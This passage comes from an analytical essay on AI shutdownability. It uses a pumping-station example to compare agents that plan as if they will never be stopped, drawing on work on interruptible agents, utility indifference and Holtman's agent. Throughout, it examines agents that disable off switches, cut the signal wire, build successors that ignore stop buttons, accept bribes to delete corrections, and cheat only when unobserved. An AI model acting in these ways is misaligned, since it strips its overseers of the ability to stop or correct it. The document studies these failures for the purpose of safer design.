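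The refinements also assume that the zero is correct. The incumbent gives entry probability zero because the entrant is in fact staying out. At the pumping station, however, the signal comes in one shift out of ten. Events that have a positive probability when everyone follows their plans are on the *equilibrium path*, and Kreps and Ramey explain that beliefs about them have to come from the players' actual strategies and the ordinary rules of probability. So the agent has to compare 90 for servicing with −9.1 for skipping. Skipping isn't a best reply to the operators' behaviour, so it isn't part of any Nash equilibrium and the refinements don't apply. Siniscalchi's condition likewise reduces to maximizing ordinary expected payoff whenever a player's initial beliefs give a positive probability to every point where that player may have to move.

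The game theorist Robert Rosenthal argued in 1980 that players should treat games in which everyone sees every move much like one-person decisions, by assigning a probability to every later move and working backwards. He applied this to a game of Selten's in which an incumbent faces many entrants in turn. By strict backward induction, the incumbent should give way every time, because fighting the last entrant is pointless, and so fighting the one before it deters nobody. But suppose ten entrants remain after the present one, and the incumbent thinks there is a 30% chance that a price war now would keep them all out. If fighting costs 2 now and each entrant kept out is worth 1, fighting gains 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 3 on average, so the incumbent should fight. This answer depends on a real probability, which the as-if assumption removes.

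Other players can exploit an agent that plans as if a possible event will never happen. Suppose only a rival can send the stop signal. Sending it lowers the rival's payoff by 10 but raises it by 50 if the station floods. The rival can't see whether the agent has serviced the valve, but it knows how the agent plans. Each pair of payoffs lists the agent's first.

| | Rival doesn't send | Rival sends |
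|---|---|---|
| Service | 100, 0 | 0, −10 |
| Skip | 101, 0 | −1,000, 40 |

The signal can't have probability zero in any equilibrium of this game. If the rival never sent it, the agent would always skip servicing, and then the rival would gain by sending it. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. The agent skips one shift in five, so the rival's expected gain from sending is 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0. The rival sends the signal with probability 1/1001, which makes servicing and skipping equally good for the agent. An ordinary planner earns about 99.9 per shift in this equilibrium. The as-if planner always skips, so the rival always sends the signal, and the station loses 1,000 every shift.

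Ignoring an event can also be an advantage if the event is an empty threat. If the entrant in the original entry game plans as if the incumbent will never fight, it enters no matter what the incumbent threatens. The incumbent then does best to give way, and the entrant gets 1 instead of 0.

This fails if the incumbent is a machine whose designers have fixed its response in advance. Such a machine can't change its response after entry, so Selten's objection that the incumbent would do so doesn't apply, and the as-if entrant gets −1. The arrangement may also benefit the incumbent's designers. Suppose a fraction p of entrants come in regardless, and the threat keeps out the rest. The machine earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. An incumbent that always gives way earns 1, because everyone enters, so the threat is more profitable if p is below 1/3.

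The result is different again if the designer changes the agent's values instead of its beliefs. Game theory takes payoffs as given, so an agent that receives the same payoff c whenever the signal arrives is a player with unusual preferences. If the signal doesn't arrive, the agent gets 101 for skipping and 100 for servicing, so skipping weakly dominates servicing. The rival's best reply is to send the signal, which gives a Nash equilibrium in which the agent knows that the signal is certain to come. Although the station floods every shift, this equilibrium is also perfect and proper, and it is the only outcome left after deleting weakly dominated plans.

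## Whether the assumption survives evidence

An agent that doesn't care about the signal can still learn that a rival is about to send it. An agent with deleted beliefs can watch the rival reach for the switch and remain certain that no signal is coming. This follows from Bayes' rule, which is the ratio formula applied to new evidence D:

P(E | D) = P(D and E) / P(D), provided P(D) > 0.

If an agent gives an event E probability 0, then P(D and E) is also 0 for any evidence D, because "D and E" can't be more probable than E alone. P(E | D) is P(D and E) divided by P(D), so it is 0 too. The agent starts from this 0 when it updates on later evidence, so that evidence can't raise the probability either.

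Enough evidence can make a tiny positive probability large. Suppose several independent warnings are each 16 times as likely if a stop is coming as if it isn't. Each warning multiplies the odds of a stop by 16, so five multiply them by 16⁵, or 1,048,576. An agent that starts at one in a million will then reach about 51%, while one that starts at zero will stay there. An infinitesimal probability hardly helps, since it stays infinitesimal after any finite number of such warnings.

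### A warning lamp

Suppose the pumping station has a warning lamp. If a stop signal is coming, the lamp lights beforehand with probability 0.8. If not, it lights with probability 0.05. The lamp therefore lights in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 of all shifts, and the probability of a stop once it has lit is

0.1 × 0.8 / 0.125 = 0.64.

When the lamp is lit, servicing the valve has an expected value of 0.36 × 100 = 36, and skipping the service has an expected value of 0.36 × 101 − 0.64 × 1,000 = −603.6. The agent with deleted beliefs still assigns zero probability to a stop, so it skips the service.

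Assigning the signal zero probability also prevents the agent from learning about other things. In the cracked pipe example, operators send most of their signals because of cracks, so a lit lamp should raise the probability of a crack from 10% to 58%. But the agent is certain that there is no signal, so it treats the lamp as unrelated to the pipe, and its probability of a crack stays at 1.1%.

The agent also has to explain why the lamp keeps lighting. Suppose it logs whether the lamp lit in each shift, but not whether a signal followed, and uses the log to estimate the lamp's false alarm rate. Because it believes that no shift has a signal, it counts every lighting as a false alarm and estimates the rate as 0.125 instead of 0.05. An agent that knew how common signals were could get the correct rate, f, from the same log by solving 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × f = 0.125.

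A longer log doesn't help, because it only makes the agent surer of 0.125. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) makes the general point that an agent whose model leaves out the truth can hold false beliefs even if it never stops experimenting. At the station, the agent might replace a working lamp.

The agent still forecasts the lamp exactly right, since the lamp does light in 12.5% of shifts. The error will show up only if something changes. If operators start sending half as many signals, the lamp will light in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of shifts, but the agent will keep expecting 12.5% until it relearns the rate.

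### A false belief that stops mattering

In Armstrong's example, nearly all of an agent's forecasts recover in this way. The agent is certain that nobody assassinated John F. Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. Just after the shooting, it decides that the films are fake and the body is a double's, and it looks for the conspirators.

The agent never finds evidence of a conspiracy to fake the assassination. After enough failures, it expects the next piece of evidence to point to an assassination too, because such a thorough conspiracy would make sure of that. If it investigates very carefully, it may even abandon the conspiracy theory. It is very unlikely that the gunman missed and the president's head exploded at that moment from natural causes, but a perfect conspiracy that leaves no trace may come to seem even less likely. The agent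 then believes in one extraordinary coincidence that will not happen again, and predicts the future almost exactly as everyone else does.

This is reassuring if the worry is that one false belief will ruin all the others. It is bad news for a designer who wants the false belief to control the agent. (Designers also want an assumption that changes the agent's view of the future but not the past, and this one ends up doing the reverse.)

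The same thing could happen at the pumping station. Suppose the agent is certain that no operator will send a signal, but allows that a fault might produce an identical-looking signal that also requires the valve to close. It starts out as if it had seen one such fault in 10,000 shifts. Over the next 100 shifts, ten signals arrive, and it attributes them all to faults. Its count is now 11 faults in 10,100 shifts, or about one in 918. Servicing the valve is worthwhile if the probability of such a fault is above 1/1001, so the agent begins to service it. The agent still believes that no operator has ever sent a signal, but this belief no longer affects what it does.

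That is good for the valve, but it also gives the agent a reason to cut the wire, which the designers wanted to avoid. If they instead assign probability zero to everything that looks like a signal, whatever its cause, Bayes' rule doesn't define how the agent should update when one arrives.

### When the signal itself arrives

The designers can prepare for this with a Popper function or a layered list, which sets what the agent believes after a signal. They have to specify both the state of the pipe and what one signal implies about later shifts.

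*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) describes an agent that replaces its prior instead. The agent has a threshold and several theories, each with its own probabilities. A "prior over priors" gives each theory a weight.

1. The agent begins with the theory that has the highest weight.
2. If that theory gave new information a probability above the threshold, the agent updates the theory by Bayes' rule.
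3. Otherwise, it goes back to the weights, updates those by Bayes' rule, and picks the theory that now has the highest weight. It then updates this theory on the information.

Suppose the agent's first theory rules out signals and has weight 0.9, while the second describes the station accurately and has weight 0.1. When a signal arrives, the weight of the first theory drops to zero and the agent adopts the second. It now correctly assigns a 90% probability to a crack. But it also expects a signal in one out of ten later shifts, so it will service the valve from then on. A single signal therefore ends the as-if assumption, unless the designers restore the first theory after every stop.

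If the threshold is above zero, the assumption can end before any signal arrives. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand, and the agent reads in its log that the lamp lit three shifts in a row. The first theory gives this a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125, below the threshold, and the second gives it 0.125³, or about 0.00195. Multiplied by the theories' weights, these become about 0.00011 and 0.00020, so the agent switches.

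Ortoleva's main axiom constrains circular reactions to news. Suppose learning of a signal would make the agent certain of a crack, learning of a crack would make it certain of a leak, and learning of a leak would make it certain of a signal. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning of any of the three. The axiom applies even to news with probability zero, which the usual axiom behind Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

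An agent that switches theories breaks Bayes' rule, so someone can make a Dutch book against it. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the losses are small if switches are rare. For example, suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays 100 if a signal comes in the fourth shift. Under its first theory the ticket is worthless, so the agent gives it away. It also pays 0.001, a price it considers fair, for a ticket that pays 8 if the lamp lights in each of the first three shifts.

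If the lamp does so, the agent switches theories, values the first ticket at 10 and buys it back for 9, for a total loss of 1.001. If not, it has lost 0.001 and given away the first ticket. The agent is sure to lose, but its guaranteed loss is only 0.001. That is less reassuring if the agent switches at every signal and its designers keep switching it back, because at the station that would happen in one shift out of ten.

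A third approach uses no numerical probabilities. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, sets out the standard theory of *belief revision*, which the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed. The agent ranks all possible worlds by plausibility. When it learns something, it believes whatever holds in all of the most plausible worlds where the new information is true. It can therefore accept information that contradicts its old beliefs without contradicting itself.

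The original theory covers only one revision at a time. For a series of revisions, the agent also needs a rule for changing the ranking. The obvious rule, *minimal revision*, works badly. It moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the new information to the front and leaves the rest in order. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case with three possible worlds, which we can adapt to the station. In the first world the wiring is faulty, in the second the pipe is cracked, and in the third both are true. The agent considers the third the least plausible.

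Suppose the wiring is faulty and there is also a crack, and the agent keeps getting evidence of each. Evidence of faulty wiring puts the first world in front, and evidence of a crack then puts the second in front. Under minimal revision, the agent goes back and forth forever and never concludes that both are true. It would reach the truth if it discarded every world that conflicted with the evidence, or if it used *lexicographic revision*, which moves all the worlds that fit the evidence ahead of all those that don't. Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision succeeds in many other cases, including every case in which some finite set of observations would settle the matter.

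Ranked beliefs can preserve the as-if assumption through any number of signals. If the designers rank histories by how few signals they contain, then even after ten signals the most plausible history is the one with no more to come. The agent accepts each signal and then goes back to expecting none. It will never learn that signals come in one shift out of ten, because learning this would mean giving up the assumption.

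### False beliefs that nobody tests

Some false beliefs last even though the agent could give them up, because nothing it does tests them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all the players follow their strategies, but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes.

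Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors. Normally both do, but occasionally one refuses, and the investors put all their money in the other. The agency's economists see that refusing produces welfare of 0 and granting produces 3.3 on average, so they recommend granting monopolies. If both countries refused, however, the investors would still invest in both, and each country would get 4. The agency never finds this out because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

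The as-if assumption can't count on this protection at the pumping station. The signal comes in one shift out of ten whatever the agent does, so something would have to keep the agent from noticing it. With the log that records only the lamp, and no news of floods, the belief that there are no signals and many false alarms would be self-confirming, but it wouldn't be if the log also recorded stops. Similarly, Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer equilibria of a related kind, in which players worry that all their models may be wrong.

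Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that switches to a rival model when the rival explains the data sufficiently better. She shows that a false model can persist against every possible rival only if it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of settling into permanently. Suppose the station's agent assumes there are no signals and fixes its estimate of the false-alarm rate at 5%. After about 70 shifts, the lamp record will typically favour the true model by 20 to 1. But if the agent can raise that estimate to 12.5%, its model fits the record as well as the true model does, and it has no reason to switch.

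Ba also finds that extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to last than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market and learn nothing, while optimists trade and find out they were wrong. An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it is like the optimist. In Thornley's example, where an agent can either work or steal, it steals and is then very likely to be stopped, which is evidence against its assumption. An agent that wrongly expected to be stopped would keep working and never discover its mistake. Fudenberg and Levine draw the same distinction between mistaken policies that governments try, and so can learn from, and good policies that they never try.

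They also point out that learning can't correct a player who is completely certain of a false belief. A zero prior can therefore last without being self-confirming, but only because the agent can't learn from the evidence it sees.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

Many agents have no explicit prior about being stopped. They learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines whether such an agent can be stopped repeatedly and still learn to act as if nobody will ever stop it again.

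Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions lower the robot's average reward for working outside, so it may learn to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to prefer carrying boxes in. To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, during which it follows a policy chosen by its designers. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best without them.

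Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target, where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards and s′ is the next state:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
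- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

If somebody interrupts the agent in s′, Sarsa uses the forced action in its update and so learns that s′ is bad. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, even though the agent couldn't take it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the agent can earn 0.9 per step in a state where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a state where people may force it to take an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8. The second is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if people interrupt at least half the time. Even then, Q-learning learns to prefer the second option, while Sarsa learns to avoid it.

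Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the forced action in its update target is replaced with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and never stops exploring. The button that interrupts the agent must sometimes fail, though less and less often, so that the agent can explore enough. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment but that no computer could run. On the schedule in that proof, about 7% of button presses would still fail after a million steps.

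Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea in small grid worlds (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017). A cell on the way to the goal stopped the agent half the time, and a button off the path disabled that cell. A2C, an algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, left the path to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers had changed the program to learn from the forced action instead of the one the agent had chosen.

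In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a goal worth 50, but drinking made it move at random most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the route as if it would not be moving at random. When it used Sarsa's update rule instead of its own, it learned to avoid the whisky.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result for Q-learning to any change that others make to an agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on the off-switch test and a smaller version of the whisky test: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy. "Virtual" Sarsa learns using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurs. The evolution strategy randomly varies the whole policy and keeps the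 changes that increase reward.

| | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's behaviour depends on the objective it ends up satisfying. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa find the best policy for a world in which nobody changes the agent's actions, while the evolution strategy maximises the reward it actually gets. Earlier researchers had suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, but virtual Sarsa does this and still behaves like Q-learning.

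In another test, a supervisor simulated each agent and blocked it from cheating on a real task if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor always caught it. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and cheated on the real task. Q-learning earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it made the reward's flaw obvious.

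The agent still won't service the valve. If a signal forces it to close the valve, Q-learning will value an unserviced station as though the agent could keep pumping. Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar problem open. If people interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m., it should prepare its work for the interruption as well as not resist it. The two suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

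### What each design can learn

Q-learning gets its as-if behaviour from the world it plans for, not from a false belief about how often people interrupt it. In this respect it resembles Holtman's planner, which learns with one model and plans with an edited copy. Here is how that planner compares at the station with the agents that have deleted beliefs or a constant payoff:

| | Deleted beliefs | Constant payoff | Holtman's planner |
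|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stop when the lamp lights | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| False-alarm rate learned from the lamp log | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Services the valve when the lamp lights | No | No | No |
| After many signals | May learn to expect "faults" and start servicing | Still skips | Still skips |

The second and third agents can learn everything the evidence shows about signals, lamps and pipes and still act as if the event will never happen, because this behaviour doesn't depend on ignorance. If the designers delete beliefs instead, they have to choose between an agent that can't learn how common signals are and one that may learn things that undermine the assumption.

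But learning accurately requires evidence, and these two agents won't seek it. Neither will give up any pumping to repair a broken lamp, because no forecast of the signal would change the agent's actions. The operators will have to maintain the lamp.

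## Whether the agent would keep the assumption and pass it on

An agent that learns how its surroundings work may also learn how it makes its own decisions. If it can rewrite its program or build a *successor* (any later version, copy or new agent it creates), it has to decide how much of its design to keep. Most as-if planners have a reason to keep planning as if the signal will never come, but no reason to keep the parts of their design that would respond if it did.

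### Plans for an event with probability zero

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its later choices match the plan it made at the start. An ordinary planner that updates by the ratio formula has this property. Suppose it plans a response to everything it may observe. The value of the whole plan is the sum, over all the possible observations, of

probability of the observation × expected utility of the planned response.

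If an observation has positive probability, the best plan must include the best response to it. When the agent makes the observation, it compares the same responses using the same conditional probabilities, so it does what it planned.

If the observation has probability zero, the product is zero for every response. At the pumping station, once the agent has serviced the valve, a plan to close it after a signal contributes 0 × 0 and a plan to keep pumping contributes 0 × (−2,000). Both plans are best, so the agent can do either when the signal arrives and still be dynamically consistent. A designer therefore can't rely on consistency to make an agent with deleted beliefs stop. (A layered list of beliefs would break the tie in favour of closing the valve.)

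A constant payoff leaves the same gap, this time because both responses to the signal are worth c, even though the signal now has probability 0.1. Soares and colleagues' agent adds the same correction to both responses, so it prefers the plan to close the valve by 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 and later carries it out. Holtman's agent departs from its plan by design. In its planning world it keeps pumping after a signal, while the real agent switches to stop mode.

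### What the agent finds when it examines itself

Suppose the agent reads its own program and asks whether an ordinary planner would run the next shift better. An outsider would say yes, since in this example, where the constant payoff is c = 0, the ordinary planner earns 90 on average and the as-if planner earns −9.1. The agent's own answer depends on which probabilities and utilities it uses for the review.

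| | Probability of a signal | Keep the present design | Become an ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted beliefs | 0 | 101 | 100 |
| Constant payoff | 0.1 | 90.9 | 90 |
| Corrected utility | 0.1 | 101 | 100 |
| Edited planning world, also used for the review | 0.1, but without effect | 101 | 100 |
| Edited planning world, but accurate model used for the review | 0.1 | −9.1 | 90 |

The agent with deleted beliefs finds the line where a designer set the probability to zero and considers it correct. If the operators' records give a probability of 0.1, it concludes that the records are wrong. The agents with altered values know that the 0.1 is right and that their owners lose 99.1 per shift on average, but their utility doesn't include this loss.

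In the last row, the agent would give up as much as 99.1 to become an ordinary planner. The same fault let a trader take 98 from an agent that planned with one probability and bet with another. Designers can avoid it by making the agent use the planning world for decisions about its own program too. They would also have to exclude any separate component, such as an automatic upgrade system, that chooses new designs by accurately predicting their results.

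Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from using it as a premise. L. Jonathan Cohen defines *believing* a claim as being disposed to feel that it is true, and *accepting* it as adopting a policy of reasoning from it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the defence but believe the opposite. Michael Bratman describes someone who plans a building project on the assumption that costs will come in at the top of the estimated range, but who would use a more likely figure when betting on the actual cost. Bratman holds that acceptance can vary with the context and depend on practical reasons, whereas belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts.

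Holtman's planner accepts, but doesn't believe, that a signal won't stop it, so it isn't deceiving itself. It might still drop the assumption. The builder accepts the high figure because running out of money would be worse than having some left over, and would drop it if that changed. The planner's assumption benefits the designers, who want an agent that doesn't guard against the signal. If the agent judged the assumption by its own accurate expectations, it would find only a loss of 99.1 per shift, unless it also valued what the designers gain.

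Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* concerns beliefs about one's own future beliefs. Roughly, on the supposition that you will give a claim probability r tomorrow, you should give it probability r today:

P(A | tomorrow's probability of A is r) = r.

The agent with deleted beliefs passes this test even though its belief is false, because it gives the signal probability zero today and is certain that it will do the same tomorrow. An agent that switches theories after an improbable observation fails. Suppose, as before, that if the warning lamp lights in three shifts running, the agent will drop the theory that rules out signals. It will then give a signal in the next shift probability 0.1, but today its probability for that signal, conditional on the lamp lighting in those three shifts, is zero. The Dutch book against such agents exploits this mismatch.

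The principle has well-known exceptions. If you expect to be drunk tonight and sure that you can drive safely, you shouldn't be sure of it now. An ordinary planner is in a similar position if it learns that tomorrow its designers will delete its belief in the signal. It has no reason to lower the probability it gives the signal today, and it would give up as much as 99.1 to prevent the deletion. This is a reason for designers to install the assumption before an agent can resist.

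### Any gain outweighs any loss

An agent would more often add some hardware or shorten a routine than replace a whole design, and the as-if assumption does more damage in these smaller changes. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the stop button, but that would take a little time and computing power.

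Their Theorem 6 covers all such cases. For an act a, N(a) is again the expected normal utility if nobody presses the button, and S(a) is the expected shutdown utility if somebody does. Take two acts, a and b, with

N(a) − N(b) = ε > 0 and S(b) − S(a) = δ > 0.

Act a is better by ε if there is no press, and act b is better by δ if there is one. The agent chooses a no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

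The proof takes one step. By Theorem 4, the corrected value of each act is just its N, so a is better by ε and δ plays no part. We can find where δ went by comparing the corrections:

f(a) − f(b) = (N(a) − S(a)) − (N(b) − S(b)) = ε + δ.

As with the unserviced valve, the correction offsets δ and adds ε, so the agent counts a as a gain even in the futures where people stop it.

An ordinary planner at the pumping station would accept a much lower payoff to keep the valve working. Suppose maintaining the valve lowers the planner's payoff without a signal from 101 to 101 − x, and makes a stop harmless. Its expected payoff is then 0.9 × (101 − x), compared with −9.1 if it neglects the valve. Maintaining the valve is better as long as x is below 100/0.9, or about 111. So the ordinary planner would maintain the valve even if that meant running the pumps at a loss, while the as-if planner would not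 accept any reduction in payoff to do so.

The same reasoning applies to every part that the agent would use only after a signal. If an agent has a second layer of beliefs containing the 90% probability of a cracked pipe, it will erase that layer to free memory worth 0.001. If it writes a program to run the station next month, and a stop routine would take up time worth 0.01, it will leave the routine out. An agent with a constant payoff would do the same. If the routine took no time, only the layered agent would have a firm reason to include it, and it would lose that reason when it erased its second layer.

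Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their aims. They want the agent to build only successors that obey the stop button, but they also want it to maximise U_N until somebody presses the button. A maximiser of U_N would take the gain of ε, so any agent that behaves exactly like one must take it too. Somebody therefore has to decide how much normal performance to give up for a working button. They add that giving the button absolute priority would not be safe, because the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

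They write that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. Thornley disagrees, and seems right about the version with a random event on the wire, because S(a) cancels out of that agent's calculation too.

### A correction that the agent can delete

The correction may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that should maximise one reward, R, up to a certain time and another, R′, afterwards. At the changeover it receives a single corrective reward, equal to what it could have earned by continuing with R minus what it expects to earn from R′ under its own policy. They point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting this correction. Because the subtracted amount is based on the agent's own policy, it cancels whatever the agent will earn from R′, so the total is always what the agent could have earned from R.

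Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less, namely 1 − ε times the expected reward from R′. The total then includes ε times what the agent earns from R′, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the arrangement. They expect this to make the correction more stable, probably without changing the agent's behaviour.

We can apply the same change to the corrected utility at the pumping station. If the correction subtracts only (1 − ε) × S(a), a press is worth N(a) + εS(a), and the whole act is worth

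N(a) + p × ε × S(a),

where p is the probability of a signal. With p = 0.1, servicing the valve is worth 100 and skipping is worth 101 − 100ε, so the agent services the valve when ε is above 0.01.

This is equivalent to the threshold in the first section, where any planning weight above 1/1001 on the signal saves the valve. When ε is 0.01, the signal counts for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and its absence counts for 1, so the signal's share of the total is 0.001/1.001 = 1/1001.

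But the value of an act now depends again on p, the probability of a signal, so the agent has a motive to influence the signal. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the agent has serviced the valve. If U_S gives a safe stop a value of 50, the shift is worth 100 + p, and the agent would give up as much as 0.9 to raise p from 0.1 to 1. If a safe stop is worth −50, the shift is worth 100 − p, and the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to cut the wire and lower p to 0. The agent has neither motive only if a safe stop is worth exactly 0, and that value changes whenever stopping becomes easier or harder.

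These motives are small, and the designers can make sure that cutting the wire takes more than 0.1 of effort. They could also fix the weight at, say, 0.002 whatever the real probability is, which would leave only the motive to manage the news.

Holtman observed this kind of leak in his car factory simulations. When he multiplied his whole correction by 0.9, the agent stopped building machinery that nobody could switch off, but it began to lobby weakly for people to press the button later.

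### The dispute over Holtman's agent

Holtman claims that his 2020 agent satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' conditions, including the one about successors. He thinks their negative result comes partly from their model, which places the utility function outside the world. Nothing can change it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else can alter it. The agent predicts how each later version of itself would act on that version's reward function, but judges the results by its current one.

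His correction also differs from Armstrong and O'Rourke's in one detail. It subtracts what an agent with the *intact* shutdown reward could earn after a press, rather than what the actual later version will earn. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 once the agent has serviced the valve. After a signal, an intact agent closes the valve and earns 0, while an altered one ignores the signal and earns −2,000.

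| | Reward after the signal | Total, subtracting what this version earns | Total, subtracting what an intact version earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | 0 | 0 + 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 + 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Altered agent | −2,000 | −2,000 + 100 + 2,000 = 100 | −2,000 + 100 − 0 = −1,900 |

With the first kind of correction, the alteration makes no difference to the agent. With Holtman's, the alteration makes the agent lose 2,000 if the signal comes. Holtman proves that his agent will avoid any change to its shutdown reward that would make it act worse as measured by the original reward, as long as the button press has some chance of happening and the change brings no other benefit.

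The simulations are consistent with this. In one, the agent could change its own rewards without losing any production. It was indifferent to raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 for an electric car built before a press, and this change would not have affected what it built. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more.

A large enough bribe can still persuade the agent to remove its correction. Holtman added an imaginary creature that offers the agent free petrol cars for doing so. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and the new version then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent accepted only offers of more than 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent might spend heavily on protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and a blackmailer could extort two cars from it with a barely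 credible threat.

Protecting its reward function doesn't make the agent careful about what it builds. In another simulation, the agent could add a second assembly line that made only petrol cars and had its own controller. It could choose a controller that stopped when told to or one that never stopped. The two cost the same, and the agent was indifferent between them. A line that never stops reduces the agent's reward after a press, but it reduces the imagined intact agent's reward by the same amount, so the loss cancels. The loss from the unserviced valve cancels in the same way.

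Holtman therefore added a second penalty, of 10,000 for every step in which an agent with the shutdown reward could no longer expect to earn at least 5. This penalty also applies in the imagined continuation after a press, so that the agent doesn't gain by changing when the press comes. The agent then built only the line it could stop. In another run, it gave up one car to keep its ability to make electric cars, which the agent without the penalty had not done.

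One of the designers of the AI with two subagents, discussing Holtman's paper online, expected the agent to do worse than these simulations suggest. Until people press the button, the agent acts as though it will pursue its normal goal forever. A successor that obeys the button will achieve less of that goal, so the agent should prefer one that ignores the button rather than be indifferent. A defender of Holtman pointed to the simulations and asked for a concrete test. The designer proposed a choice between two machines, one that makes a petrol car at every step forever and one that switches to electric cars when people press the button.

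Under Holtman's formula, the critic seems right about these machines if there is no second penalty. In Holtman's simulation, the main agent controls the assembly line, and the imagined agent with the normal reward never stops it. The critic's machine responds to the button directly, so it switches even in the imagined continuation, where it then makes cars worth 1 instead of 2. The agent therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button. The second penalty should reverse this preference. With Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, making petrol cars forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 under the shutdown reward, so the machine that ignores the button incurs the penalty at every step. After a press, the machine that responds to the button is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and incurs no penalty.

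So the defence depends on the penalty, which covers only what the shutdown reward measures. Holtman gives the example of a helper that builds engines instead of whole cars. His shutdown reward counts finished cars, so none of his agents has a reason to make this helper stoppable. He expects that an advanced agent, unsure what it will need later, would usually want helpers it could stop and redirect. He also suggests making stoppable components the cheapest ones on the market.

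Even a good definition of stopping would leave hard cases. Holtman imagines an agent that starts and subsidises a hobby club, whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's petrol cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent should probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

### Sticking to incomplete preferences

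Gaps in an agent's preferences, like the one Thornley wants between long and short lives, can expose it to a money pump. The person choosing ice cream in his comparison may swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. Each swap is acceptable, but the person ends up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences, and if it came to prefer long lives, it would have a reason to resist being stopped.

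Thornley's answer is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that has given up mint with chips refuses plain mint from then on. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it makes a preference between two flavours depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that designers only need to be able to train an agent to choose this way, whether or not it is rational. He also expects a competent deployed agent to give every length of life some probability, whichever option it chooses. Its preferences between such options can be complete.

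But a second money pump threatens the agent even then. Neutral agents violate *independence*, the axiom that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we mix each with the same third option in the same proportion. Here is one of Thornley's examples, told as a choice about shutdown:

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | earns 1 (probability 0.8) | earns 6 (probability 0.2) |
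| Resist | earns 1 (probability 0.2) | earns 5 (probability 0.8) |

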